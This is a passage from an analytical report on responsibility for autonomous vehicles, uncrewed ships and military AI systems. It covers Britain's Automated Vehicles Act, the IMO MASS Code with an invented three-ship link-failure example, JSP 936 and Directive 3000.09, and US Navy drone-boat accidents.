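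The self-driving entity may also have to answer for an operator's honest mistakes. For example, a well-trained remote worker with enough time might still advise a lorry to go through a closed road. If the operator has met all its licensing requirements, the exception does not apply and the regulator can act only against the entity. This gives the entity a strong reason to check which operators it allows to run its vehicles.

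One company may hold both roles, and the Department for Transport has promised an integrated scheme for such companies. A robotaxi firm that runs its own software would have no other company to blame. It would also have no separate operator with good reason to complain about software that keeps stopping vehicles in traffic lanes.

The insurer and the developer may still argue over the insurer's access to vehicle data, which Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as one of the most significant unresolved issues. The Act allows the government to make regulations requiring companies to share this data, but until it does, an insurer may have to sue a developer to find out why a lorry stopped.

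### Comparison with Germany and the United States

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The law divides the duties among the manufacturer, the vehicle's keeper and a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person rather than a company. The supervisor can switch off the self-driving function and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, but does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle must not carry out an approved manoeuvre that would endanger people.

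If the lorry had stopped in Germany, the technical supervisor would have had a personal duty to take the necessary safety measures straight away. The keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle, must make sure somebody performs the supervisor's role. It is liable for accidents even without proof that it was at fault, and its insurance must also cover the supervisor.

The German scheme identifies the person who should have responded, and gives that person the authority and means to do so. But the supervisor also needs time, which depends on how many vehicles the keeper assigns to each supervisor. A supervisor who receives 50 alerts at once could become a moral crumple zone. Britain avoids this by giving the duty to the operator, which controls the staffing. But an operator can then assign the duty to no one on its staff, as Cruise did with its briefings to regulators. A British operator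 would do well to name a responsible person for each shift.

In the United States, the federal government sets standards for vehicles and can require recalls, while the states decide who may use them on the road and who counts as the driver. State laws differ. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the self-driving software the operator under traffic law. Florida treats the software itself as the operator, which leaves unclear who should pay a fine.

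An injured person in the US generally has to rely on state negligence and product liability law. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, and many states require a claimant who alleges a defective design to show that a reasonable alternative existed. In the lorry case, the car's driver would need an expert and the developer's data to show that the software could safely have reached the lay-by. Suing may be worthwhile for a serious injury but not for a dented car. A lawsuit can uncover internal documents and lead to much larger damages, but many cases settle first. The British system is better for somebody who needs compensation quickly, if the insurer accepts that the vehicle was driving itself.

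### The scheme so far and London's safety drivers

The 2018 Act's rules on insurers are in force, but most of the newer scheme is not. At the end of May 2026, the official online text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still marked Part 1 as prospective, meaning not yet in force. Part 1 creates the self-driving entity and the licensed operator.

The government has started with passenger services and advertising. On 22 May 2026 it opened applications for permits to run pilot taxi and bus services (Department for Transport, *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*, 2026). Local transport authorities must consent to these services. In July it put regulations before Parliament to reserve words such as "driverless" and "self-driving" for authorised or officially listed vehicles (Department for Transport, *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles*,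 2026).

Consultation on the draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. Parliament must approve the final version before the government can authorise any vehicle. The call for evidence on licensing, sanctions and investigations closed in March, and techUK expects a consultation on the remaining rules around the turn of the year. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). That leaves little time to draft the rules on staffing, response times and data.

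On 3 September 2026, Uber began offering rides in London in cars driven by software from Wayve, a British company. A licensed safety driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. The service fits the scheme awkwardly because passengers experience it as a self-driving taxi, although the car probably has a driver in law. Because the safety driver is monitoring the road, the car does not travel autonomously under the 2024 Act. The safety driver also lacks the immunity of a user-in-charge, because only an authorised vehicle can have a user-in-charge.

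The 2018 Act probably does not help somebody injured by one of these cars. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold, argues that the safety driver's presence appears to rule out the insurer's automatic liability, because that liability depends on the vehicle not needing a person to monitor it. Whether it does would depend on the safety driver's duties, not only on where they sit. If the firm is right, an injured cyclist would have to prove that the safety driver was negligent or that the car or its software was defective.

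A permit under the 2024 Act would not change who is driving. The Act allows permits for trials of vehicles still under development, so a service with safety drivers could qualify, but the permit would exempt the service only from taxi, private hire and bus law. The safety driver in London is therefore in much the same position as Vasquez was in Tempe, and needs the kind of supervision that Uber introduced only after that crash.

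## The international code for autonomous ships: a human master who may be ashore

Britain will divide an absent driver's duties between two organisations, but the new international rules for uncrewed cargo ships keep one person, the ship's master, in charge and let that person work from an office on land. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the rules in May 2026, by resolution MSC.595(111), as the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). They took effect on 1 July.

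The Code is voluntary. Its provisions almost always use "should" rather than "must", and they bind a shipowner only if the flag state (the country whose flag the ship flies) decides to apply them.

### Which ships the Code covers

The Code covers cargo ships subject to the main safety treaty for shipping, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), and the control centres that operate them remotely. It applies when the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for a ship's autonomous or remote functions. It excludes warships, other government ships on non-commercial service, and high-speed cargo craft. IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to ships under 500 gross tonnage, which would include small survey vessels.

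The Code can apply to a ship with people aboard if autonomous or remote technology supplements or replaces work the crew would otherwise do. For example, a container ship might keep its engineers on board while people ashore navigate it. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, Kasimatis expects ships to adopt the technology piecemeal, with limited remote control becoming widespread well before fully autonomous international shipping. He writes for DNV, a classification society that checks ships against technical standards and sells this service for autonomous ships. Even the *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship that DNV describes as the world's first autonomous one, has operated under human supervision since 2022.

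### One master at a time

The Code's central rule is that a human master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, in every operating mode, and should have the means to intervene when necessary. The master may be on board or at a control centre, but if anyone else is aboard, the master should be too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment.

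This last rule limits how many masters a ship can have. Neither it nor the rest of the Code expressly allows or forbids one person to command three ships at once, although several provisions are written on the assumption that a control centre will run more than one ship.

A title alone would not make a distant master fit to answer for a ship. The Code does better than that, and its provisions cover all four parts of the test for a capability gap:

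| Condition | What the Code calls for |
|---|---|
| Information | Outputs that operators can understand and check, and enough information to grasp the situation |
| Time | "Ample time" to take responsibility, and an override that works immediately |
| Authority | A company safety system that preserves the master's overriding authority |
| Means | An override that is simple to use and independent of the system it controls |

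In the Code, overriding means taking over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. Operators should be able to override the navigation system from anywhere that has control of navigation. The override needs to be independent of the navigation system because a frozen navigation program could otherwise block the override command. But an override from the shore travels over the communications link, so it can only be as reliable as that link. The Code therefore also calls for the link to keep its full capacity after any single failure.

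The software should let operators verify what it is doing and take over quickly enough to minimise the risk. Auditors should be able to trace it to the organisations that developed, deployed or operate it. This traceability requirement is less demanding than a chain of responsibility that leads to a named person or role-holder. An investigator might trace a faulty update to a supplier with 400 employees and still not know who approved the update.

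Ships and control centres should store their operating data for at least 30 days and give it to the flag state and accident investigators on request. The data should be detailed enough to reconstruct both the remote operation and the automated decisions. Thirty days is enough to investigate an obvious collision but may be too short to reveal a recurring fault. The control station at Nogales froze nine times in the three months before the Predator crashed, and a record covering only the last month could have missed some of those failures.

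### Certifying the control centre

A control centre should have a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Before issuing one, surveyors test the centre and its connection to that ship. The certificate comes with a record of the centre's operating restrictions and of the quality of connection the flag state has accepted.

Each ship also needs its own document setting out the minimum staff for safe operation, and the centre needs one for every ship it runs. These documents could mislead if a flag state read them separately, because a centre with three ships and a single engineer might list her in all three documents. The Code therefore calls for a master plan that covers watchkeeping across the whole centre, and every flag state that issued one of the documents has to approve it. Staffing should also allow for fallback states and emergencies, but the Code gives no numbers. Such an allowance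 could prevent the kind of shortage that slowed Waymo's answers during the power cut.

If a company changes how it operates a ship, it should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The Code's example is a centre that was approved for one ship and takes on a second. Under the Code, it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind the approval. "May" is too weak, and the review should be automatic, because a second ship always reduces the attention available for the first unless the centre adds staff.

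### From the operational envelope to the fallback state

Under the Code, each autonomous or remotely operated system has an operational design domain, which sets out its limits. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which describes where and in what conditions it can operate safely, what connection it needs, and how people and machines divide the work.

A system can therefore fail without the ship having to stop. Suppose that an uncrewed ship has two radars, and that its envelope allows it to continue with one as long as visibility is at least two miles:

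| What happens | State of the ship | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Both radars work | Normal | Continue |
| One radar fails in clear weather | Degraded, but still within the envelope | Alert the operators and continue |
| Fog then cuts visibility to one mile | Outside the envelope, so it enters a fallback state | Slow down, leave the traffic lane and hold position |
| A current carries the ship towards rocks | Beyond what the fallback can handle | Start a contingency plan, such as calling a tug |

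If the ship instead kept going through the fog at full speed, it would be outside its envelope but not in a fallback, which the Code calls an unsafe state.

Unlike the "minimal risk condition" in road rules, the Code's fallback response covers entering the fallback state, staying in it and recovering from it, and should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment throughout. A similar rule for cars would have applied when the Cruise car travelled 20 feet with a woman underneath. The Code also calls for machinery that can support the planned fallbacks even if the link fails, and for an anchor that the ship or its remote operators can drop. A designer who followed it would at least have to consider what happens if the fallback needs an engine that has stopped.

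Proving that a ship meets these rules is harder than writing them was. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, a blog post for the professional institute IMarEST, Liam Talbot, who co-chairs the institute's group on autonomous ships, calls fallback possibly the most complex part of the Code. He asks which measurements mark the boundary, how a ship can tell it is getting close, and what would show that its fallback is safe. In the radar example, somebody has to justify the two-mile figure, and the ship has to estimate visibility using cameras that the fog also affects. Talbot expects the problem to be harder for a tug in a busy harbour than for a survey vessel off the coast.

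### Three ships and a failed link

An invented example shows how these provisions fit together. A company operates three small container ships, *Alder*, *Birch* and *Cedar*, from one control centre, with nobody aboard any of them. The flag state has allowed one master to command all three. Anna is finishing her shift and Ben is taking over:

1. At 19:30 Anna starts to brief Ben, one ship at a time.
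2. At 19:42 Ben accepts responsibility for *Alder*, and the centre records the time.
3. At 19:50, halfway through the briefing on *Birch*, the centre loses its link to that ship. *Birch* is travelling at 12 knots, with a ferry route three nautical miles ahead. The backup link fails too, because both aerials on the ship use the same power supply.
4. At 19:51, after a minute without contact, *Birch* enters its fallback state. It slows down, turns away from the ferry route and holds position.
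5. At 19:52 an alert warns that a fishing boat is crossing ahead of *Cedar*.
6. At 20:10 *Birch* restarts its communications equipment and the link returns.

Anna is still the master of *Birch*. The Code says that an incoming master should have enough time to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship before taking responsibility, and Ben had not finished his briefing. This is clear only because Anna transferred the ships separately and the centre recorded the time. If she had said "they're all yours" at 19:45, she and Ben might now disagree about who was in command.

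For 20 minutes Anna cannot see or steer *Birch*. The ship is supposed to notify its operators when it enters a fallback state, but it has no way to do so. The centre therefore has to treat silence as an alarm, and Anna has to know in advance what *Birch* will do after a minute without contact. She can then give the coastguard and the ferry company the ship's last position and its likely movements. Without the fallback, *Birch* would reach the ferry route in:

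3 nautical miles ÷ 12 knots = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes

That is plenty of time for a telephone call, and far more than anyone had in Tempe or San Francisco.

*Cedar* is the harder problem. Anna could pass it to Ben at once, but he knows nothing about the fishing boat. She would do better to keep command of *Cedar* and have another qualified operator deal with its alerts. The Code calls for workstations that sort alerts by ship and can pass one ship's alerts to somebody else. It also calls for dedicated operators, including the master, to be able to take control of a ship in an emergency until the emergency is over. A master with three ships cannot be dedicated to one without neglecting the other two. A centre that gives one person several ships should therefore keep a second master on standby, already briefed on all of them.

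| | What the Code calls for | What that means at 19:52 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Stay responsible until the transfer is complete | Warn other ships about *Birch* and keep command of *Cedar* |
| Ben | Understand a ship before taking command of it | Look after *Alder* and decline a hurried transfer |
| Control centre | Monitor the links, organise alerts by ship and have enough qualified staff | Raise the alarm about *Birch* and put an operator on *Cedar* |
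| Company | Prepare for emergencies and document who does what | Have standby staff and a tested plan for a lost link |

If *Birch*'s fallback had failed and the ship had hit a ferry at 20:05, Anna would have been responsible under the Code but unable to steer. It would be fair to ask her whether she had checked the voyage plan, which the master has to approve, and whether she had warned the ferry, but not to blame her for the steering. The company would have more to explain, because the link is supposed to survive a single failure such as the loss of a shared power supply.

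Transferring a ship between two centres is riskier. Under the Code, nobody should be able to control a ship from two places at once, both the ship and the centre should show where the ship is being controlled from, and control should not lapse during the transfer. The two ends should also synchronise all the necessary information, which would include settings like the lever that stopped the Predator's engine. If the link drops just after Anna's centre sends the command to transfer *Birch*, Anna cannot tell whether the ship received it. Sending more messages over an unreliable link cannot make both ends certain that they agree, so the designer has to choose a safe default. *Birch* could stay in its fallback state until one centre reconnects and both masters have agreed by telephone who is in command.

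### Can a flag state control a ship with nobody aboard?

The legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, argues that the more precise danger in the new rules is a capability gap rather than a responsibility gap. There will always be a master to name, but that person may be unable to do the job. He identifies four aspects of the Code that bear on it:

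- **Knowledge:** whether the master can judge if an output is reliable, which need not mean following every step of the computation.
- **Time:** whether delays or fast automated decisions leave a real chance to intervene.
- **Organisation:** whether clear lines of authority connect the master, the operators, the centre and the company.
- **Evidence:** whether investigators can later establish what happened and whether intervention was realistically possible.

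Evidence differs from the others because a good record would not have helped Anna steer *Birch*, but it would help her afterwards by showing that she couldn't.

Da Luz connects the capability gap to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 94 requires each state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships flying its flag. Every ship must be in the charge of a suitably qualified master and officers, but the convention does not make their legal authority depend on being on the bridge. A flag state can therefore accept a master ashore, as long as the arrangement gives that master effective control. Flag states can use the Code as a common way to check this, although da Luz warns against treating a voluntary code as one of the "generally accepted" international regulations that Article 94 requires states to follow.

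Control over a shared centre could still have gaps. If *Alder*, *Birch* and *Cedar* flew three different flags, three governments would have to approve the same master plan for staffing. If one of them withdrew the centre's certificate for *Birch*, the Code would have it review the other certificates it had issued to the centre, but not those issued by the other two. Those two governments might continue to rely on a centre that the third had found unsafe.

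The duty to rescue is a difficult test of effective control. Under Article 98, states must require masters to help anyone in danger at sea and, where reasonable, to go as fast as possible to people in distress. The Code therefore calls for each ship to have a rescue plan and rescue equipment that works without a crew. As da Luz points out, appointing a master achieves nothing here unless the ship can carry out a rescue. An uncrewed ship could lower a net, but somebody too cold to climb would still need help from another vessel.

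The Code's drafting also has a flaw concerning rescues. Under the Code, a ship should shelter the people it picks up and give them a way to talk to the control centre. Once they are aboard, the rule that the master should be on the ship when there are "crew or persons on board" would seem to apply, but no master can get there. IMO was presumably thinking of planned crews and visitors, and could make an exception for rescues when it revises the text.

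### Does required oversight contradict autonomy?

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, objects that the Code defines autonomy as operation without human intervention, then requires human oversight and control. She doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice under these rules. She worked from a late draft, before the final text was public, so her points need checking against the version IMO adopted.

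The adopted definition calls equipment autonomous if its designers have built and verified it to decide on control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". This describes what the equipment can do and does not prohibit anyone from supervising it, so there is no contradiction in the definitions. An aircraft's autopilot, for example, can hold a course by itself while a pilot watches.

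Friedman's practical point is stronger: the draft acknowledged the tension without resolving it, and the adopted text still does. It says only that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", and concludes that the crew and remote operators responsible should "always be able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. Nobody can meet that standard. Anna could not take over *Birch* during the outage, and people who supervise reliable machines for hours become slower to notice problems. The standard also excludes ships that nobody supervises. A more realistic rule would state how quickly an operator must be able to take over each function, and require the ship to remain safe by itself until then.

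Two of her other concerns do not survive the comparison:

- Friedman understood the draft to require a minimum crew on board. The adopted text allows "onboard crew and/or remote operators", and leaves it to each ship's staffing document to specify which roles are ashore. The flag state can still insist that particular tasks be done on board.
- She found it unclear whether a control centre could run without people. The adopted text defines a remote operator as "a qualified person". Software may supervise other software, but there must still be a human master.

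Friedman also asks whether a spill from an autonomous ship would count as pollution, because the law of the sea defines pollution as something that humans introduce into the sea. The definition includes indirect introduction, which should cover a spill from a ship that people built, loaded and sent out. She suggests that keeping a human in the Code might help solve this. Her concern about coastal states is harder to dismiss. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through a country's territorial waters, but a ship could lose that right if its cameras and radar gather information that threatens the country's security. The Code does not set out how a coastal state could check what a passing ship records.

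### What the Code leaves open on liability

Da Luz explains that the Code deals with operational responsibility and does not determine civil or criminal liability, or which person or company the software's actions are attributed to. If *Birch* had sunk a ferry, national law and other treaties would determine whether the victims could claim from the shipowner, the control centre or the software supplier. They would also determine whether a prosecutor could charge Anna, and in which country, since she might work in one country, command a ship registered in another and have the accident off the coast of a third. The Code has no equivalent of Britain's rule that an automated vehicle's insurer pays first.

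A separate company may run the control centre under its own safety system. The certificates should then make clear how that system relates to the shipowner's. That would help to show who was supposed to do what, but not who pays. Kasimatis says one important question that remains is how to divide responsibility in practice between the ship, the master and the centre. Until somebody answers it, courts and companies may read "responsible at all times" as a reason to blame the master for everything, making her a moral crumple zone.

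The Code may still affect court cases indirectly. Da Luz expects that how flag states apply it could shape what governments and the industry consider reasonable. A shipowner who ignored the Code's advice on backup links might then find it harder to deny being careless.

### The timetable to 2032

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the route to a mandatory code:

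- **December 2026:** the Maritime Safety Committee re-establishes a working group to design an "experience-building phase", in which states and companies collect evidence on how the voluntary Code works.
- **2028:** work begins on the mandatory version and on a new SOLAS chapter to give it legal force.
- **By 1 July 2030:** IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code.
- **1 January 2032:** it enters into force.

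The December session has produced no result yet. IMO's invitation to member states, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), schedules it for 14 to 18 December.

Kasimatis defends the voluntary start as a way to learn from practice before fixing the rules, which makes sense for a technology that ranges from survey boats to container ships. But if the working group only begins to design the phase in December 2026, those drafting the mandatory code in 2028 may have little more than a year of organised evidence. Few ships operate without a crew, so the number of accidents will reveal almost nothing. If 20 such ships sailed for a year, and a serious accident happened once in every 100 years of a ship's operation, the expected number would be:

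20 × 1/100 = 0.2

Even ships five times as dangerous would be expected to have only one accident. Da Luz therefore wants the phase to test difficult situations rather than count voyages without casualties. He suggests transfers between centres, weak connections, alerts from several ships at once, software updates that change who does what, and attempts to override the system under time pressure. Near misses and failed interventions would be especially informative, but companies have little reason to report them voluntarily. Flag states could make reporting a condition of approval now, without waiting for 2032.

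## Military uncrewed systems: named officers, command responsibility and the UN talks

The international shipping code excludes warships, so a navy that sends out an uncrewed boat decides for itself who answers for it. In Britain, named people from a ship's captain up to ministers share that responsibility, and official policy advises some of them to refuse a system they cannot control. The main instruction is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It covers most military uses of AI, from recognising targets to personnel work, so it applies to a boat that uses AI to steer itself but not to a simple one that a person steers by radio.

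### From the minister to the user

Under JSP 936, each use of AI gets a rating for ethical risk, which combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical | The second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A Defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
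| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Royal Navy, which may delegate the decision |

Below the people who approve it, the chain continues down to the user:

1. The head of each organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Every year the organisation's board sends the second permanent secretary a statement on the ethics of its AI, backed by evidence.
2. The senior officer makes sure that AI projects have proper checks and that people know their roles.
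3. A Senior Responsible Owner leads each project, and must tell the senior officer about any that carries medium or high risk.
4. A duty holder answers for the risk to life once the system is in use.
5. The commanding officer makes sure that the crew have the right training and follow the rules.

JSP 936 states that the operator and the duty holder are not solely responsible for how a system behaves. Somebody must also answer for earlier contributions, such as the accuracy of the data that trained the software. This makes it harder to turn the operator into a moral crumple zone. When developers hand a system over to the forces, the developers' senior officer must check that the receiving organisation has people in place to answer for it. The receiving organisation's senior officer must then understand and accept the risk.

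The weak point is the rating. It measures residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose that an uncrewed patrol boat makes a dangerous turn on one voyage in 100, and the planners expect its remote operator to catch 99 out of 100 such turns:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000 voyages

If the operator is looking away for a third of the time, as Rafaela Vasquez was in Tempe, the real figure is:

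1/100 × 1/3 = 1 in 300 voyages

The true risk is more than 30 times the planners' estimate, and the decision may have gone to somebody too junior.

### What a duty holder does

The British forces developed their present system of duty holders after Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed all 14 people aboard. A duty holder is a named person who is personally answerable for the risk to life from an activity. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues explain in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* how this works in the Royal Navy, where Spayne is a weapon engineer. A ship's commanding officer may accept minor risks but must refer major ones to more senior duty holders. In an emergency the commanding officer may break the rules without asking if the breach is justifiable, but remains answerable for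 it however great the danger.

The navy normally checks separately whether equipment is safe to operate and whether its crew operate it safely. Spayne and colleagues compare these checks to a car's roadworthiness certificate and its driver's licence. Software that learns fits neither category, because the people who certify equipment cannot predict all the software's decisions, and the people who train crews do not know how to examine the data it learned from.

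They illustrate the problem with an imaginary fire on a ship. The ship's management software calculates that the engineers in a burning compartment can neither escape nor put out the fire before it reaches a leaking fuel valve. It seals the compartment and floods it with gas, which saves the ship and kills the engineers. A human chief engineer might have done the same, or might have waited. If the software acts within seconds, nobody can reconsider its choice, so the duty holder has to answer for having let software make that choice.

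Spayne and colleagues propose a third certificate, for systems that are "safe to operate itself safely". A system would first get an interim certificate and would earn a full one through long, reliable service. This is sensible, but a major software update could make much of the earlier evidence irrelevant. JSP 936 partly addresses this by requiring teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update.

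Their proposal comes from doctoral research that was still under way, and they had not finished validating it. A more immediate difficulty is that most of the 20 people they interviewed from the ministry and industry confused automated systems, which follow fixed rules, with autonomous ones. A duty holder who makes this mistake may accept an autonomous system based on tests that suit a much simpler machine.

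### When a duty holder should refuse

The UK Ministry of Defence's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), directly addresses the capability gap in its principle of responsibility. *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, a training card produced with the ministry's research laboratory, explains that under this principle nobody may use a system without clear lines of responsibility, and a duty holder should not accept that responsibility unless satisfied that they can exercise "control commensurate with the various risks".

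So a duty holder needs more control over a weapon than over a camera drone. Suppose that a navy asks a captain to accept an uncrewed boat that will guard a harbour. The four-part test gives her grounds for her decision:

| | She could accept if | She should refuse if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She has test results for the installed version of the software, including its failures | The supplier keeps the failures secret |
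| Time | The boat slows down near other craft early enough for somebody to stop it | It can ram a dinghy before anybody could react |
| Authority | She can cancel a patrol herself | Only a project manager with a deadline can cancel |
| Means | A separate signal cuts the engine | The stop command depends on the software that has failed |

The captain could also accept the boat on conditions. JSP 936 suggests limits on place, time and function to keep a system's behaviour within bounds, so she might accept it unarmed, in daylight and in a closed part of the harbour. If the navy later wanted to send it into a busy strait, somebody would have to re-examine who controls it and who answers for it. An advance control directive, which a commander signs before a weapon goes out of reach, would record the same kind of limits.

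The rule has two weaknesses. First, it uses "should", which in JSP 936 marks recommended practice, rather than "must", which marks an obligation. Second, if the captain refuses, the risk may go to a more senior duty holder. An admiral has more authority than she does, but no better view of the harbour and no faster way to stop the boat. Referring a decision upwards makes sense when the risk is too great for a captain to accept alone, but not when the problem is that nobody can control the boat.

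### What the ministry has done so far

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the first year of the Responsible AI Senior Officers, shows that the ministry has appointed the officers JSP 936 calls for. Seventeen organisations have one, including the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force and the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. More than half have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and the ministry has produced a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. Some organisations have also appointed less senior officers in individual units, who can report incidents and pass on concerns.

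The officers' job is to set up the system of checks. They do not test AI, certify it or decide when to use it in operations, and the report acknowledges that they lack some of the powers they need to change their organisations. If a boat hit a swimmer, it would be unfair to blame one of these officers for the collision, but the officer could reasonably be asked why nobody had checked whether the boat could detect swimmers.

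All the organisations named a shortage of qualified and experienced staff as their biggest problem. The shortage affects the duty holders directly, because a captain who cannot judge test results herself needs an adviser who can.

The report gives no figures on how well the checks work. It does not say how many AI systems the forces use, how many fall into each risk category, how many projects went to ministers, or whether a duty holder has ever refused one. It also does not count halted systems, although JSP 936 says that a system behaving outside acceptable limits must come out of use until it is reviewed. The report claims that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but its evidence is a summary of the organisations' own accounts. Some details would have to stay secret, but the ministry could publish the number of refusals and halts without naming the weapons.

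Suppliers are a further gap in the chain, because they do not have to appoint their own Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of the ministry's handbook for people who work with AI. The ministry relies instead on contracts and on documents that describe each model and system, including its risks and limits. These documents can give a duty holder the information she needs only if the supplier knows about any weaknesses and records them.

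### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is a narrower policy. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department first issued the directive in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

| | British JSP 936 | American Directive 3000.09 |
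|---|---|---|
| Covers | Most military uses of AI | Weapons with autonomous functions, but not unarmed platforms |
| Human role | Meaningful human control, in a form that suits the context | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
| Senior approval | Depends on the ethical risk | Required for most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves |
| Testing | Across the conditions the system is designed for, including rare cases, and beyond them | Under realistic conditions |
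| Exceptions | A team may adapt the rules if it assesses the extra risk | Senior officials may waive the review for urgent military need |

Judgment can require less than control. A commander who studies a valley, finds no civilians and launches a missile she cannot recall has exercised judgment, but she has no control over the missile once it is in flight. British policy calls for control over a system's operation and effects, but it also lets the form of human involvement vary, so the two countries might well approve the same missile. The difference between judgment and control matters most for a weapon that spends hours searching for a target, because circumstances may change after launch and make the original decision wrong.

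The senior review requires three of the department's most senior officials to approve such a weapon before its formal development, and three to approve it again before the forces receive it. The directive exempts some weapons, including supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person to act could be fatal. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that the directive never makes clear which level of judgment is appropriate, and that officials can waive the review with little transparency. The waiver is the more serious flaw, because it is meant for urgent needs, when people are most likely to overlook a weapon's faults.

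In 2026 a Senate committee tried to define the phrase in a bill. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, a fail-safe return to manual control, enough monitoring data, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. These requirements cover most of the four-part test, but the bill does not specify how long the supervisor should have to act, and a supervisor could not stop an attack that takes half a second.

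The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a rapid update, and a week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would protect testing and human judgment. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for keeping the existing definitions and bringing them up to date. The 2023 version applies until the department issues a replacement.

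Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised targeting guidance, approved in April 2026, describes a future in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them, and adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That reply describes current practice, so it need not contradict the guidance. But a person who monitors actions started by software has the same job Vasquez had in Tempe, probably with less time to react.

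### Two accidents with drone boats

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a Californian harbour during a US Navy test when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that a Navy spokesperson said the vessel had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a fault had sent it.

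A few weeks later, in another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported in August 2025 that one boat was made by BlackSea and the other by its rival Saronic. BlackSea had also built the vessel under tow in June. An anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

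Several organisations each controlled part of the arrangement:

| Organisation | Its part | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| BlackSea and Saronic | Built the boats | Fit a switch that disconnects the engine during a tow |
| L3Harris | Supplied software that controlled some of the boats | Make the software reject a start command during a tow |
| Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office | Acquired technology for the tests | Require the suppliers to test their products together |
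| Navy | Ran the tests | Disconnect the engine before towing, and stop every boat when one stalled |

Suppliers that each test only their own half would miss this kind of fault, because the boat may obey every command correctly and the software may send every command correctly while only one of them registers that the boat is under tow. The captain of the support boat had no warning and no way to stop the towed boat's engine. Only someone with authority over both the boat and the software could guarantee that the engine would stay off, and the Navy was in the best position to appoint that person.

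The same applies to the second accident. If officials had time to work on the stalled boat, someone may also have had time to order the other boats to stop. That person would have needed a stop command that worked on every boat, whichever company had built it.

British policy would have helped if the Navy had followed it. A duty holder would have had to ask what control she had over an engine that could start on a stray signal, and JSP 936 recommends analysing how AI behaves alongside the systems it interacts with. Directive 3000.09 would have helped less, because its central phrase concerns the use of force and the danger in June came from an engine. If the boats were unarmed, the directive did not apply to them.

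After the second accident, the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to Reuters. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause does not establish that the software was at fault, and the Navy has not published an account showing whether the supplier, the boat builders or its own staff made the decisive mistake.

The Pentagon has since tried to concentrate authority over uncrewed systems. In July 2026 it created a single manager for buying them (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In October the defence secretary proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by 2 December an internal memo had set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single buyer could require every boat to accept the same stop command, but the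 new post helps only if the manager uses it to make suppliers test their products together.

### When the state answers

These accidents happened in tests at home. In war, international law adds two kinds of responsibility, one for the state and one for individual commanders. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, points out that Australia's allies use different policy phrases but base them on the same law.

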